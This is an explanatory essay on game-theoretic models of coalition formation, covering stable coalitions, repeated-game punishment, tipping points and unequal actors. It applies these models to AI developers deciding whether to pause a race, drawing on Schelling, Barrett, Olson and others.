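In the first row, three actors cooperate, though cooperation by all could bring each actor 390. In the last row, almost everybody cooperates, but there is little to gain. Adding up the payoffs shows that a coalition of k achieves exactly k/n of the total gain available, so the shares here are 3%, 17% and 91%.

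Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached the similarly pessimistic conclusion that when many countries share a resource, treaties that no outside authority can enforce can do little to improve on what countries would do without them. Barrett used two models. In one, the number of signatories and the terms of the agreement are settled together. In the other, countries face the same choice repeatedly and can renegotiate. Carraro and Siniscalco likewise reported that stable coalitions usually have few members however many countries are negotiating, but noted that Barrett had found large stable coalitions in 1991 with one particular formula for countries' welfare.

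The size of the stable coalition therefore depends a good deal on the shape of the payoffs. If one developer is enough to cause the full harm, k is five and the stable coalition includes everyone. In *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games*, Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli (2021) give an example in which eight users each choose how much to take from a shared resource, rather than just whether to abstain. A user's payoff is the amount it takes multiplied by the fraction left over. The coalition sets its members' take first, and the outsiders respond. In this example, a coalition of five is stable.

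The stable coalition includes five of the eight users but achieves little. It reduces the users' total take from 89% of the resource to 87.5%, when 50% would be best. Each member's payoff rises only from 1/81 to 1/80, because the three outsiders take more as the five take less. The coalition achieves about 7% of the possible gain, so even a large stable coalition may do little good.

Carraro and Siniscalco proved that members can't enlarge a stable coalition by using their own gains to pay outsiders to join, unless somebody is committed to staying. The developers' case shows why. If a fourth developer joins a coalition of three, the original members gain 0.09 each, or 0.27 in total, which is more than enough to cover the newcomer's loss of 0.06. But each original member would then get 0.220 by leaving, and only 0.160 less its share of the payment by staying.

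If the original three developers are bound to keep pausing, they can pay the other two to stay. Each of the two would gain 0.05 by leaving a coalition of five, so payments totalling a little more than 0.10 are enough to keep both in. The three can easily cover this from the 0.57 they gain between them from the expansion. This still requires a way to bind the three, which is easier than binding all five but is the original problem on a smaller scale.

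### Would the others really stop?

The coalition of three holds only if the two left behind would resume racing after a departure. If they keep pausing, each gets only 0.011 less than it would by racing, so they have very little reason to resume. Suppose restarting work lowers a developer's payoff by 0.02. The two would then rather keep pausing, and the leaver would get about 0.12 after subtracting its own restart loss, instead of the 0.07 it got as a member. A public promise to keep pausing, or a sincere belief in the pause, could have the same effect, because the more determined the members are to keep pausing whatever happens, the safer it is for one of them to leave.

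The leaver might also expect somebody to take its place. If the two remaining members resume racing, either of the original outsiders could restore the coalition by joining it, and would get 0.07 instead of 0. The leaver would then be outside a coalition of three and would get 0.22. But the outsiders can see this too, and may hold out, hoping the leaver comes back.

The test for internal stability covers only one move, so it misses these possibilities. Ray and Vohra instead required each coalition to predict correctly how everyone else would regroup. In their example, regions control pollution at a rising cost, all regions benefit equally from the total reduction, and members of a coalition split its gains equally. If all four regions cooperate, each gets 8. But a region can get 9.5 by staying out, because it can predict that the other three will still gain enough to cooperate. So one region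 stays out and the other three cooperate.

With five regions, all cooperate. If one left, the other four would split again into one and three, and the region that left would get 10.5, less than the 12.5 it gets if all five cooperate. Full cooperation fails again with six or seven regions, returns with eight, and then doesn't return until there are 13. For any number of regions, the total gain is greater than the most that half as many could achieve, which is much better than in the 100-actor example with b at 4.

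Ray and Vohra assumed that agreements were binding and that a coalition couldn't change its members once it had formed. Their model therefore concerns who would sign an agreement and doesn't test whether they would stay. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, described this as one of two approaches to coalitions. Researchers using this approach assume that people will keep an agreement and study how they reach it, while those using the other study the strategies that hold a non-binding agreement together.

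The same kind of foresight can still keep members in a coalition they are free to leave. If one of five pausing developers leaves, it gets 0.310 at first. But one of the remaining four then has a reason to leave too. Once it does, only three are pausing and the first leaver gets 0.220, less than the 0.260 it had been getting while it paused. A developer that foresees the second departure will stay, so a coalition of five can hold even though a coalition of four can't.

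This depends on how quickly the second departure follows. If the coalition of four lasts for more than about 44% of the period that matters to the first leaver, the leaver's average payoff exceeds 0.260 and leaving was worthwhile. The second departure might well be delayed, since each of the four would rather be the one that leaves than one of the three that remain.

### When the choice repeats

Suppose the five developers face the choice every year instead of once, with the same payoffs each time. This ignores the possibility that a catastrophe ends the game. The members agree to pause as long as every member does, and to race forever once any member breaks the agreement.

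Let d be the weight a developer gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. It is lower if the developer is impatient or doubts that the race will last another year. A member that keeps the agreement gets P(m) every year. One that secretly resumes racing gets Q(m − 1) until the others notice, and nothing afterwards. If they take T years to notice, keeping the agreement is at least as good when

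d^T ≥ 1 − P(m)/Q(m − 1).

The left-hand side is the weight the developer puts on the first year after discovery. Patience and fast detection can therefore substitute for each other, so an impatient member may still keep the agreement if the others would notice a breach quickly.

| Size of coalition | Lowest d if the others notice after a year | Longest delay if d is 0.9 | Longest delay if d is 0.5 |
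|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 6.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 4 | 0.27 | 12.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 5 | 0.16 | 17.3 years | 2.6 years |

Here a larger coalition is easier to hold together, because its members have more to lose if everyone goes back to racing. A less demanding agreement is even easier to sustain, but it brings smaller gains. If all five adopt the safeguard that halves a developer's risk, a member gains only 0.009 a year by secretly dropping it, and a d of 0.07 is enough to deter this if the others notice after a year.

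These figures are reassuring only if the others can take away the advantage of a breach by resuming the race. If a year of secret work gave one developer a lead that the others could never close, they would have nothing left to threaten it with.

The threat must also be one that members would carry out. No single developer would gain by pausing alone while the rest raced, so none has a reason to abandon the punishment by itself. The same logic underlies the *folk theorem* in game theory, which says that sufficiently patient players who expect to keep meeting can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it to. But the group may have a reason to abandon the punishment together. After a breach in a coalition of five, all five would be better off forgiving it and going back to 0.26 each than racing forever.

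Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argued that this makes the folk theorem a poor guide to treaties, because governments can renegotiate and often do. He wrote that there may then be no self-enforcing treaty that sustains full cooperation among three or more countries. He added that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains. A country then has more to gain by free riding, so deterring it takes a harsher penalty, which also does more harm to the countries that impose it.

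Renegotiation can bring the coalition back down to k, as in the earlier group of ten, where an actor loses 5 by holding back and gives each of the others 2. If all ten have agreed to hold back, a member that breaks the agreement gets 18 for one round instead of 13. Suppose that, to be readmitted, it must hold back alone for the next round while the other nine race. Those nine would get only 2 each during the punishment, compared with 13 if they forgave the offender immediately, so they would forgive it.

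In a coalition of four, each member normally gets 1. If one member breaks the agreement, the other three get 2 each while the offender holds back alone, so they prefer to punish it. In a coalition of five, each member normally gets 3, so the others would rather forgive an offender than punish it and get 2. Four is therefore the largest coalition that can credibly use this punishment, and k for this group is also 4. In the notation of the straight-line case, the punishment is credible when mb − c is no more than b.

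All ten might still sustain restraint with a narrower punishment. Suppose only three of the nine race for a round, while the offender and the other six hold back. The three get 14 each, so they have no wish to forgive. The offender gets 7 instead of 13, and this loss of 6 offsets the 5 it gained from the breach if d is at least five-sixths. But the six innocent members also get 7 instead of 13, so they would much rather forgive the offender, and the scheme works only if the three can refuse.

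Carraro and Siniscalco doubted that countries would use pollution as a punishment. Cutting emissions often requires investments that a country can't undo, and polluting more would harm every country, including the one doing the punishing. A developer may be able to restart work more easily than a country can rebuild a dirty power station, but a return to racing would still raise the risk for everyone, including the members that kept the agreement.

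Members can sometimes punish an offender without causing more of the harm they agreed to prevent. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, includes a threat to restrict trade with countries outside it. When Russia threatened not to comply, members threatened to restrict its trade, and Barrett says this worked. He thinks the threat was believable mainly because members worried about leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty, and so had their own reasons to restrict trade.

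The penalty has to be large enough to deter a member from leaving. A country that gives proper notice can withdraw from a treaty and no longer has to comply with it, so rules against cheating are of little use if withdrawal goes unpunished. Barrett also argues that a credible penalty that deters withdrawal will deter smaller breaches, because the worst a member can do is behave as if it had never joined.

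### What an alliance can enforce

Returning to universal racing after a single breach is a crude response, and members of a coalition can also adjust by degrees to what others did in the previous round. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, studied groups that do this in a game repeated indefinitely. A *zero-determinant strategy* is a rule for responding to the last round that fixes a straight-line relationship between a player's own average payoff and that of the others, whatever the others do. If several players adopt the same rule, they form an alliance and enforce

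outsiders' average payoff = s × allies' average payoff + (1 − s) × l.

The allies choose s and l, within limits. If s is 1, the two averages are equal, and the alliance is "fair". The allies can achieve this if each shows restraint with a probability equal to the share of the other players who did so in the previous round. For example, if three of the other four players showed restraint, the ally does so with a probability of 75%.

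An "extortionate" alliance sets l at the payoff from universal racing and s between 0 and 1, so outsiders gain only a fraction s of what the allies gain above that level. A "generous" alliance sets l at the payoff from universal restraint and bears more than its share of any shortfall below that level.

What an alliance can enforce depends on its size. In the public goods game that Hilbe and colleagues analysed, players pay into a pool, and the organiser multiplies the total by r and divides it equally among all n players. Each contribution of c therefore returns rc/n to each player, and a coalition breaks even when it contains a share 1/r of the group. An alliance needs a share of at least 1 − 1/r to extort without limit, or to set the outsiders' average payoff anywhere between the payoffs from universal racing and universal restraint.

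These two shares always add up to 1. With 20 players and an r of 4, five break even by contributing on their own, but it takes 15 to control what the others get. Fifteen are needed because the allies can hold the outsiders to the racing payoff only if the outsiders couldn't gain by cooperating among themselves. When k is a small share of the group, a fairly small number of outsiders can do well without the alliance, so a coalition that has only just become viable has limited power over them.

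Hilbe and colleagues simulated 500 random groups of seven, with an r of 3. Extortionate alliances gained the biggest advantage over outsiders, but generous alliances, when large enough, earned the highest payoffs for their own members. Forgiveness can help because an ally that strikes back at every defection also reduces the other allies' payoffs and can set off a long round of retaliation.

Members can be only so generous before someone gains by abandoning the rule. When every player uses the same generous rule, each player's own slope must be greater than (n − 2)/(n − 1) to prevent this. That bound is 0.75 for five players and 0.99 for 101, so in a large group the members' rule has to be almost exactly fair.

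Hilbe and colleagues took the alliances as given and left the question of how they form for later work. Their players see how many others cooperated in each round and care only about their average payoff over an unlimited number of rounds, so a heavy early loss does not matter to them. Developers that discount the future, or that can hide a breach for a year, would have less control over one another than these results suggest.

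## Testing whether outsiders would follow

When some developers pause, the others may start to prefer pausing too. If enough of them do, the pause needs no punishments or payments to last. The *crossing point* is the number of others who must show restraint before an actor prefers restraint. On a diagram that counts only the others, this is where the restraint curve rises above the racing curve. At k, the restraint curve is above the baseline, which is the payoff when nobody shows restraint, but it may still be below the racing curve.

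In the five-developer example, the curves never cross because racing is dominant. But that example is built on the assumption that a developer loses the same amount by pausing however many others pause. Under a different assumption, the curves can cross.

### A cost that falls as others pause

Suppose a pausing developer loses 0.05 for each developer still racing, instead of a fixed 0.15. It then loses 0.20 if it pauses alone and nothing if everyone pauses. For now, assume the racers gain nothing from its loss.

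| Other developers pausing | Your payoff if you pause | Your payoff if you race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.134 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.011 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 0.260 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.310 |

k is still 3, because two pausers lose 0.011 each and three gain 0.120. But each of the three has only two others pausing with it, and would get 0.139 by going back to racing. A developer that sees three others pausing would rather join them, and once it has, the fifth would too. Four pausers therefore sustain themselves. (The crossing point is also 3 here, but it counts only the others, so three developers are enough to gain and four are enough to stay.)

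A coalition of exactly three is unstable because each member would like to leave and each of the two outsiders would like to join. If an outsider joins first, all five developers end up pausing. If a member leaves first, the other two have even more reason to leave, and all five end up racing. The three would need to commit to pausing only until a fourth developer joined, rather than permanently.

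This depends heavily on the racers gaining nothing. If customers who leave a paused developer go to its rivals, racing becomes more attractive with every pause. Once each racer picks up more than about 27% of the 0.05 that each pauser loses to it, a fourth developer no longer has reason to join three pausers, and only a pause by all five sustains itself. Above 50%, racing is again the dominant strategy. k stays at 3 because it doesn't depend on what the free riders gain. We therefore need to know where the lost business goes to claim that outsiders would follow, but not to claim that three would gain.

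Schelling drew curves of this kind, with one equilibrium where everyone races and a better one where everyone shows restraint. He pointed out that a coalition can be large enough to gain but too small to get the others to join. Each member of such a coalition would do better by leaving, as in a multi-person prisoner's dilemma, but members of a larger coalition would not. One of his examples is carrying a weapon, which a person may prefer to do if everybody else is armed but not if nobody is. In a footnote, he asked whether nuclear weapons might be similar, with nations in place of individuals.

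### Too few people to reach the crossing

Schelling argued that a multi-person prisoner's dilemma can be a "truncated dual equilibrium", a situation that would have a second equilibrium if it included more people. His diagram shows one pair of curves cut off at three population sizes. The following example uses invented numbers, but he used its subject, two-way radio, elsewhere in the article.

A radio costs 15. Each other radio in the area is worth 4 to someone who owns one and 2 to someone who doesn't, because people without a set can borrow a neighbour's in an emergency. If five people buy radios, each gains 1, because the other four radios are worth 16 to each buyer. If only four buy, each loses 3, so k is 5. With seven other owners, a person is still slightly better off not buying (14 compared with 13), but with eight, buying is better (17 compared with 16).

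A group of 20 people has two equilibria, one in which nobody owns a radio and one in which everyone does. Nobody wants to be the first to buy one, but once nine people have radios, everyone else wants one too. In a group of eight, each person has only seven others to talk to, so not buying is dominant, although all eight would gain 13 each if they all bought. This is a multi-person prisoner's dilemma, and they would need an enforceable agreement to solve it. In a group of four, a radio costs more than it is worth even if everyone has one, so there is no dilemma.

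Schelling also notes that when nearly everyone has a radio, you may prefer to save the money and use a friend's. The restraint curve then crosses the racing curve a second time, from above, and in the better equilibrium some people have no set of their own. He compared this to a committee meeting that people don't want to attend if there won't be a quorum and don't need to attend if the room is already full.

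Adding people doesn't always make the restraint and racing curves cross. Schelling's argument requires payoffs to depend on the number of people who show restraint, not their share of the group. The restraint curve must also rise faster than the racing curve. In the lake exercise the curves are parallel, so adding villages wouldn't make them meet.

For the developers who lose 0.05 to each racer, the crossing point is harder to reach in a larger group, because each prefers to pause only if at most one other is still racing. With ten developers, k is 6, but a developer outside the coalition prefers to pause only once eight others have paused. With only two developers, each prefers to pause even if the other races. A merger between developers could therefore make the crossing point easier to reach, whereas in the radio example a smaller group makes it impossible to reach.

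### Moving first

When nobody has paused, a developer that expects the others to keep racing has no reason to pause, even though a better equilibrium exists. Heal and Kunreuther (2010) studied games in which each person who switches makes switching more attractive to the others. They called a group a *tipping set* if, once its members are certain to switch, the only equilibrium is for everyone else to switch too. In the five-developer table, any three developers are a tipping set. In the ten-developer version, a tipping set needs eight developers, though six are enough for a coalition to gain by pausing.

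In their simplest example, ten players each get 0.5 by staying as they are, and a player who switches gets 1 for every other player who has switched. One player switching is enough to make all the others follow. The first to switch gets 0 instead of 0.5 for one round, and after that everyone gets 9. The loss is very small, but in a game played once, with everyone else staying put, it is enough to keep anyone from switching. If staying put is worth 4 instead of 0.5, five players have to switch before the others will follow.

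Reluctance can also differ between players. In another of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, staying put is worth 0.91 to player 1, 1.82 to player 2, and so on up to 9.1 for player 10. If player 10 switches, player 1 follows, then player 2, and the cascade continues until all ten have switched. No other player can start the cascade alone. Universal switching is not an equilibrium here, although Heal and Kunreuther described it as one. Player 10 gets 9 when everyone has switched and would get 9.1 by switching back. Player 10 would therefore have to be paid or compelled to switch, and then kept from switching back.

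Heal and Kunreuther also gave a rule for finding the smallest tipping set: start with the actors whose switch most increases others' incentive to switch. This works if everyone is equally reluctant. In the example with player 10, however, every player's switch is worth the same to the others. Player 10 matters because he would never follow anybody else, so any set that gets everyone to switch must include him. An organiser should therefore look for actors who won't follow, as well as those whose switch most influences others.

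In *Network Threshold Games*, a preliminary draft, Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024) gave each actor its own crossing point and its own set of others to watch. One can find the largest group that would sustain itself by starting with everybody taking part, removing those who would rather not, and repeating until nobody else wants to leave. One can find the smallest by starting with nobody and adding those who would join at each step.

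Suppose that, of five developers, one would pause alone, two would pause if at least two others did, one would pause if at least three others did, and one would never pause. If nobody has paused at the start, the first developer pauses and no one follows. If everybody has paused at the start, only the last developer drops out. Either one developer or four could end up pausing, depending only on what the middle three expect of one another.

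Choosing in sequence can remove that uncertainty. Langtry and colleagues reported that the largest group forms when participation benefits the others and actors choose one after another, in any order, with full information. To see why, suppose each developer in the five-developer table makes one public, irreversible choice. The fifth will pause if three others have. Knowing this, the fourth will pause if two have, and the third will pause if even one has. The second would therefore pause even if the first had raced, because the last three would follow. The first knows the others will pause either way, but it does better by pausing (0.410) than by being the only racer (0.310), so all five pause.

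The reasoning fails if developers can't see earlier choices. In *To Join or Not to Join*, Chen and Deb (2016) simplified Schelling's game so that staying out always has a payoff of zero. Free riding therefore gains nothing, and the members of any coalition large enough to gain want to stay in it. Each actor could see only how many had joined by some earlier point. Universal refusal remained an equilibrium whatever actors could see. But when Chen and Deb repeatedly eliminated choices that could never do better than an alternative, everyone joined, provided there was a long enough chain of actors in which each one's choice affected what the next could see. The more participants a coalition needs to gain, the longer this chain has to be.

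Developers would need to verify whether a rival had stopped work, and an announcement may not be enough. Schelling made a similar point about concealed weapons, which leave people unsure how many others are armed and therefore which choice is better for them. A pause that developers can secretly reverse creates the same uncertainty, because the fourth developer may not believe that the first three are still pausing.

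### Following as a group

With the original fixed cost of 0.15, no developer prefers to follow alone, however well it can see the others. Two or more outsiders might still follow together. Schelling suggested treating the first coalition as settled and asking whether the remaining people could form a viable coalition of their own.

Suppose three developers have paused and will stay paused, which leaves a risk of 0.19. If the other two also pause, they remove this risk and each gives up 0.15, for a net gain of 0.04 each. If only one of them pauses, it loses 0.06 on net and the other gains 0.09. The two are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement that ends as soon as either breaks it could keep both paused.

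If four developers have paused, the last would gain only 0.10 by pausing and lose 0.15. It has nobody left to make an agreement with, so it stays out. The four that paused get 0.160 each, whereas a coalition of three followed by a coalition of two would give everyone 0.260. Recruiting a fourth developer too early therefore leaves each of the first three 0.10 worse off. Schelling meant this when he wrote that a coalition can be "too large".

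You can test whether outsiders would follow by comparing their payoff from racing with their payoff if everyone showed restraint. If three participants pause, each racer gets 0.220, less than the 0.260 from universal restraint, so the outsiders could still gain by pausing together. If four pause, the remaining racer gets 0.310 and would gain nothing by joining them.

In the earlier group of ten, where holding back costs 5 and gives each of the others 2, every new coalition needs at least four members to gain. A first coalition of six leaves four people, enough for a second. A first coalition of seven leaves three, who would each lose 1 by holding back together. Starting with four doesn't guarantee that everyone will join a coalition either, because if only four of the remaining six form the next one, the last two are too few to form a third.

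A coalition that has grown too large could threaten to resume racing unless the remaining outsiders join. The threat would reduce the fifth developer's payoff from staying out from 0.310 to 0, while joining would still give it 0.260. But each of the four members would lose 0.160 by carrying out the threat, and they can't make it if they have already convinced everyone that they will pause whatever happens.

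### Two disciplined blocs

Everyone may already belong to one of two groups, each able to act as a single bloc. Schelling's examples include unions, trade associations and university faculties. Such groups matter because they exist before the problem arises and have ways of making decisions and keeping members in line.

Suppose there are six developers in two equal blocs of three, each with the usual 10% risk. A bloc that pauses lowers the risk by 0.198 if the other bloc races and by 0.271 if the other has paused. What each bloc prefers depends on the cost of pausing to each member:

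- Below 0.198, each bloc prefers to pause whatever the other does.
- Between 0.198 and 0.271, each prefers to do the same as the other, and both are better off if both pause.
- Between 0.271 and 0.469, each prefers to race whatever the other does, though both would gain if both paused. The blocs are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Schelling found these three outcomes and a fourth, in which each bloc prefers to do the opposite of the other. In his numerical example, each person gets 3 if both blocs hold back and 0 if both race. If only one holds back, its members get 1 and the racers get 4. The fourth outcome can't happen with the six developers, because a bloc's pause is worth more when the other has paused too.

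It is also the only one of the four in which a bloc gains by splitting its members between the two choices. If both blocs in Schelling's example do this, half the members of each hold back and the average payoff is 2.5, less than the 3 they would get if everyone held back. If one bloc knows how the other will react, it can do better by holding back less and leaving the other to make up part of the difference. In the example, it does best when none of its members hold back. Three-quarters of the other bloc then hold back, and the first bloc gets 3 per member while the second gets about 1.1.

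Schelling counted nine possible patterns for blocs of unequal size. The payoffs per member below are for five developers in blocs of three and two, with a fixed cost of 0.15. The larger bloc's payoff is listed first.

| | The bloc of two pauses | The bloc of two races |
|---|---|---|
| **The bloc of three pauses** | 0.260, 0.260 | 0.070, 0.220 |
| **The bloc of three races** | 0.139, −0.011 | 0, 0 |

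The larger bloc does better by pausing, whether or not the smaller one does. The smaller bloc does better by matching the larger, so all five developers pause. Neither bloc could raise its members' combined payoff by having only some of them pause. When the five developers acted separately, racing was the dominant strategy for each, and the technology and its costs were the same.

Each bloc can now decide for all its members. Each developer would still gain by racing while the rest held back, so the bloc of three and the bloc of two both need some way to stop their own members from racing. Companies bound by one regulator might have a way to do this, and a group of states that already makes joint decisions might have one to some extent, but companies that merely share an opinion would not.

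The outcome also depends on how the developers are divided into blocs. If four form one bloc and the fifth is on its own, the four pause and the fifth races, as it would if a first coalition of four had formed.

### Joining against one's interest

People can prefer to join a coalition and still wish it had never formed. Heal and Kunreuther credit the economist Avinash Dixit with a 2003 model of "entrapment", in which some people join a club whose existence makes them worse off. They saw something similar in the sociologist Mark Granovetter's account of delinquent boys. Most of the boys didn't particularly want to steal cars, but once others had joined in, a boy who held back would lose status.

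Suppose five companies can each buy a safety certificate that costs 5 and does nothing for safety. Customers grow more suspicious of uncertified companies as more companies buy one, so an uncertified company loses 2 for each certified competitor. If a regulator persuades three companies to buy certificates, the other two will also buy them, because each would lose 6 by going without. All five are then worse off by 5 than if none had bought one, but no company will give up its certificate, because it would lose 8 without it.

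This group has a crossing point but no k, since no coalition of any size gains from the certificates. Counting new members would make the scheme look beneficial, because the last two companies joined quickly and willingly. You can see that they have lost by it only if you compare their payoff with the original baseline.

The companies were trapped because staying out became worse than the baseline as others joined. In the earlier developer example with falling costs, the payoff from racing is never below the baseline, so any developer that chooses to follow must end up above it. This may not hold if an agreement punishes outsiders, for example by restricting trade with them. The penalty lowers the payoff from racing and brings the crossing point closer, but some of the developers that then join may have been better off with no agreement.

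## Finding the smallest coalition when the actors are unequal

The developers in the earlier examples all posed the same risk and lost the same amount by pausing, so it didn't matter which three of them paused. If they differ, the two largest may gain by pausing together while the three smallest would lose, so the number of developers no longer determines whether a coalition gains. The task is then to list every *smallest viable set*, which is a group whose members would all gain by restraining themselves together while everyone else raced, and which contains no smaller group that could do the same. With five actors there are 26 groups of two or more to check, and with ten there are 1,013. Ranking the actors often makes most of this checking unnecessary.

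### Ranking the actors by cost

Late in his article, Schelling warned that if each person has a pair of arbitrarily shaped payoff curves, what a group wants will depend on exactly who is in it. He therefore let people differ in only one respect at a time. Suppose everyone's restraint is worth the same and everyone benefits equally from it, but some people lose more than others by holding back. You can then rank people from those who lose least to those who lose most and plot, for each size of coalition, the payoff of the last person to join. Schelling called this curve the "Marginal Individual Right Value". If the last person gains, so does everybody ahead of them in the ranking, because they get the same benefit and lose less by holding back.

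In the earlier group of ten, each actor's restraint was worth 2 to each of the others and cost the actor 5. Suppose the costs now run from 2 to 21:

| Place in the ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of restraint** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| **Payoff as the last to join** | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

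The smallest coalition that gains still has four members, as it did when the costs were equal, but now it must consist of the first four actors. The fifth actor would only break even if it replaced one of them. The coalition can grow to eight members before anyone loses by joining.

Schelling's own diagram looks much like this. The roughly 30% of the population who give up the least by restraint can form a viable coalition, and it can grow to about 90%. The last 10% give up too much to join a coalition of any size. Schelling added that the curve might never rise above the baseline, even if most people would gain from restraint by everyone.

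In another of his diagrams, everyone loses the same amount by holding back alone, but some people benefit more than others when more people hold back. A viable coalition can include up to 80% of the population. The other 20% benefit so little that they would lose by joining, yet the group's total payoff is largest if they do. The group of ten has the same problem. Each act of restraint is worth 18 to the other nine actors combined, so the total is largest when everyone with a cost below 18 holds back, including the ninth actor, who loses 1.

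### Five developers of different sizes

Ranking by cost alone works only if everyone's restraint is equally useful. Suppose instead that five developers, A to E, cause 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10% of a harm that costs each of them 100 if all five race. When some of them pause, the harm falls by their combined share. Pausing costs each developer 46, whatever its size. (These numbers are invented too.)

If A pauses with any other developer, they remove at least 50% of the harm and both gain. B and C remove only 40% between them, so they need D or E as well. B, D and E remove 45% and lose 1 each. There are therefore six smallest viable sets:

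- A with B, C, D or E
- B and C with D or E

Racing is still the dominant choice, because even A saves itself only 40 by its own pause.

The smallest coalition that can gain has two developers, but only four of the ten possible pairs gain. Eight of the ten possible trios gain, and so does any group of four. But C, D and E would each lose 11 if only those three showed restraint. The example still has a single threshold, but it is 46% of the harm rather than a number of developers.

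You can sometimes still count members by using Schelling's rule that an actor of double strength counts as two. If two members of the original group of ten equal actors merged, the merged actor could form a viable coalition with two others, so three organisations would count as four. But the rule requires a stronger actor to be more strongly affected by others too, and A causes four times as much harm as D without suffering any more from it. If A did suffer four times as much, and also lost four times as much by pausing, the six smallest sets would stay the same, because A's gain and loss from joining would have grown in proportion.

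The answer changes if a larger developer loses more by pausing but suffers no more from the harm. Suppose each developer's cost is 1.2 times the share of the harm it causes, so the costs are 48, 30, 18, 12 and 12. A developer then gains if the others in its coalition remove more than a fifth of what it removes itself. A has the highest threshold, at 8% of the total harm, and any partner removes at least 10%. Every pair is therefore viable, and k is 2 again.

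Some pairs are much more useful than others, though. D and E gain 8 each but remove only 20% of the harm. A and B remove 65%, and A gains 17 while B gains 35. If A pauses with E, A gains only 2 while E gains 38, so a small error in estimating A's cost could make that pair unviable.

In both versions, an actor gains by pausing when its coalition's combined share of the harm exceeds C/H, where C is what the actor loses by pausing and H is what it would lose from the whole harm. This ratio is the actor's threshold. A set is viable if its combined share exceeds the highest threshold among its members, so you can rank the actors by threshold and check only the member of each set with the highest one, much as Schelling checked the last person to join. Every threshold is 46% in the first version, while in the second they range from 12% for D and E to 48% for A.

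When thresholds differ, adding a member can make a viable set unviable. Suppose pausing costs 1.6 times a developer's share. D and E remove 20% of the harm at a cost of 16 each, so they gain. If A joins them, the three remove 60%, but A's cost is 64, so A is worse off than if everyone had raced, even though D and E are much better off than before. So you have to check larger sets separately, even if they contain a smaller one that works.

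### When the shares don't add up

All these calculations assume that harm is additive, meaning that a developer's pause removes the same amount of harm no matter who else has paused. The next table sets everyone's cost back to 46 and varies only how harm depends on the racers' combined share of the activity.

| The harm is | Smallest viable sets |
|---|---|
| proportional to the racers' share | A with any other; B and C with D or E |
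| proportional to the square of their share | A alone; B with C, D or E; C, D and E |
| proportional to the square root of their share | A and B with any other; A, C, D and E |
| complete as long as anyone races | all five |

In the second row, the early pauses remove most of the harm. When A stops, 60% of the activity continues, but the harm falls to 36% of its original level. In the third row, most of the reduction comes from the later pauses. When A and B stop, activity falls by 65%, but 59% of the harm remains. With the same five developers, shares and costs, the smallest coalition may therefore be one developer or all five, depending on how harm changes with activity.

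The list also shows which developers are indispensable. In the first row, no developer belongs to every set, so if any one of them doesn't pause, the others can still gain. In the third row, every set includes A, so the others can't gain without A, however many of them pause.

When risks are independent, as in the earlier example of five equal developers, the value of a pause depends on how many others have paused. There are then no fixed shares to add, so you have to calculate the payoff for each group directly.

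Leakage makes the shares unreliable too. Suppose A and D pause and the other three take up a tenth of the harmful activity that A and D gave up. The pair then removes 45% of the harm instead of 50%, which is no longer enough.

### When one member is enough

If pausing cost 38 instead of 46, A would gain 2 by pausing alone, because its pause is worth 40 to each of the five developers, including itself. A would then be a viable set by itself, and k would be 1. The five would be a *privileged group* in Olson's sense, meaning that one member's share of the total benefit (here, A's 40 out of 200) exceeds the total cost.

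The other four get 40 each without doing anything. None of them would follow A, because even B would lower its own harm by only 25 at a cost of 38.

Olson expected the member with the most at stake to be the one who contributes. *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, a chapter on game theory and shared resources from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, disputes this. In one of its examples, two fishermen each earn 10 and would earn only 2 if foreign trawlers entered their waters. Lobbying the government to keep the trawlers out costs 4. If the fishermen split the cost, they have 8 each. If one pays it all, he has 6 and the other has 10.

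Each fisherman would lobby if the other didn't, since 6 is better than 2, but each would rather leave it to the other. Game theorists call this a game of *chicken*. The two could toss a coin to decide who lobbies, which gives each an average of 8, and neither would gain by ignoring the result. If they chose independently, each lobbying with probability two-thirds, they would average 7.33, because one time in nine nobody would lobby.

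Who gives way depends on more than who has the most to lose. A rich party that can commit first to doing nothing may leave a poorer one to act. FAO gives the example of an irrigation canal shared by a rich landowner with other assets and a poor one with no other assets. The poor landowner maintains the canal because he can't risk letting it fail. But extreme poverty can have the opposite effect, because someone who can't afford to conserve a resource alone can't be pressured into it, and the richer user has to act instead.

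A is in a similar position to the rich landowner. At a cost of 38, B and C would gain 2 each by pausing without A, and B, D and E would gain 7 each. If A could convince the others that it would race whatever they did, one of these sets might form, and A would get at least 40 instead of 2. But B and C would each still prefer to let somebody else pause, so they would need an enforceable agreement, and A might wait for one that was never made.

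### Does order among states need one dominant power?

Scholars of international relations argued over the same question on a larger scale. In 1973 the economist Charles Kindleberger wrote that a stable world economy needed exactly one stabiliser. He saw stability as a public good that states would undersupply unless one dominant state had both the interest and the capacity to provide it. His argument, which *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) traces to Olson, became the theory of hegemonic stability.

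The theory generalised from only two cases, Britain in the late nineteenth century and the United States in the mid-twentieth, when trade and currency exchange were unusually open. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, noted that researchers were beginning to question whether Britain had been dominant in any meaningful sense. He nevertheless accepted that an actor large relative to the whole group has more incentive both to provide a common good and to organise others to provide it.

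In terms of viable sets, Kindleberger claimed that one state could be enough and that no group of smaller states could replace it. Snidal challenged the second claim in 1985. He argued that the theory must assume that states cannot act collectively. If they can, a small group can take over from a declining leader. He used simple formal models to argue that the leader's decline might even produce a better outcome for states as a whole and a better distribution of the benefits.

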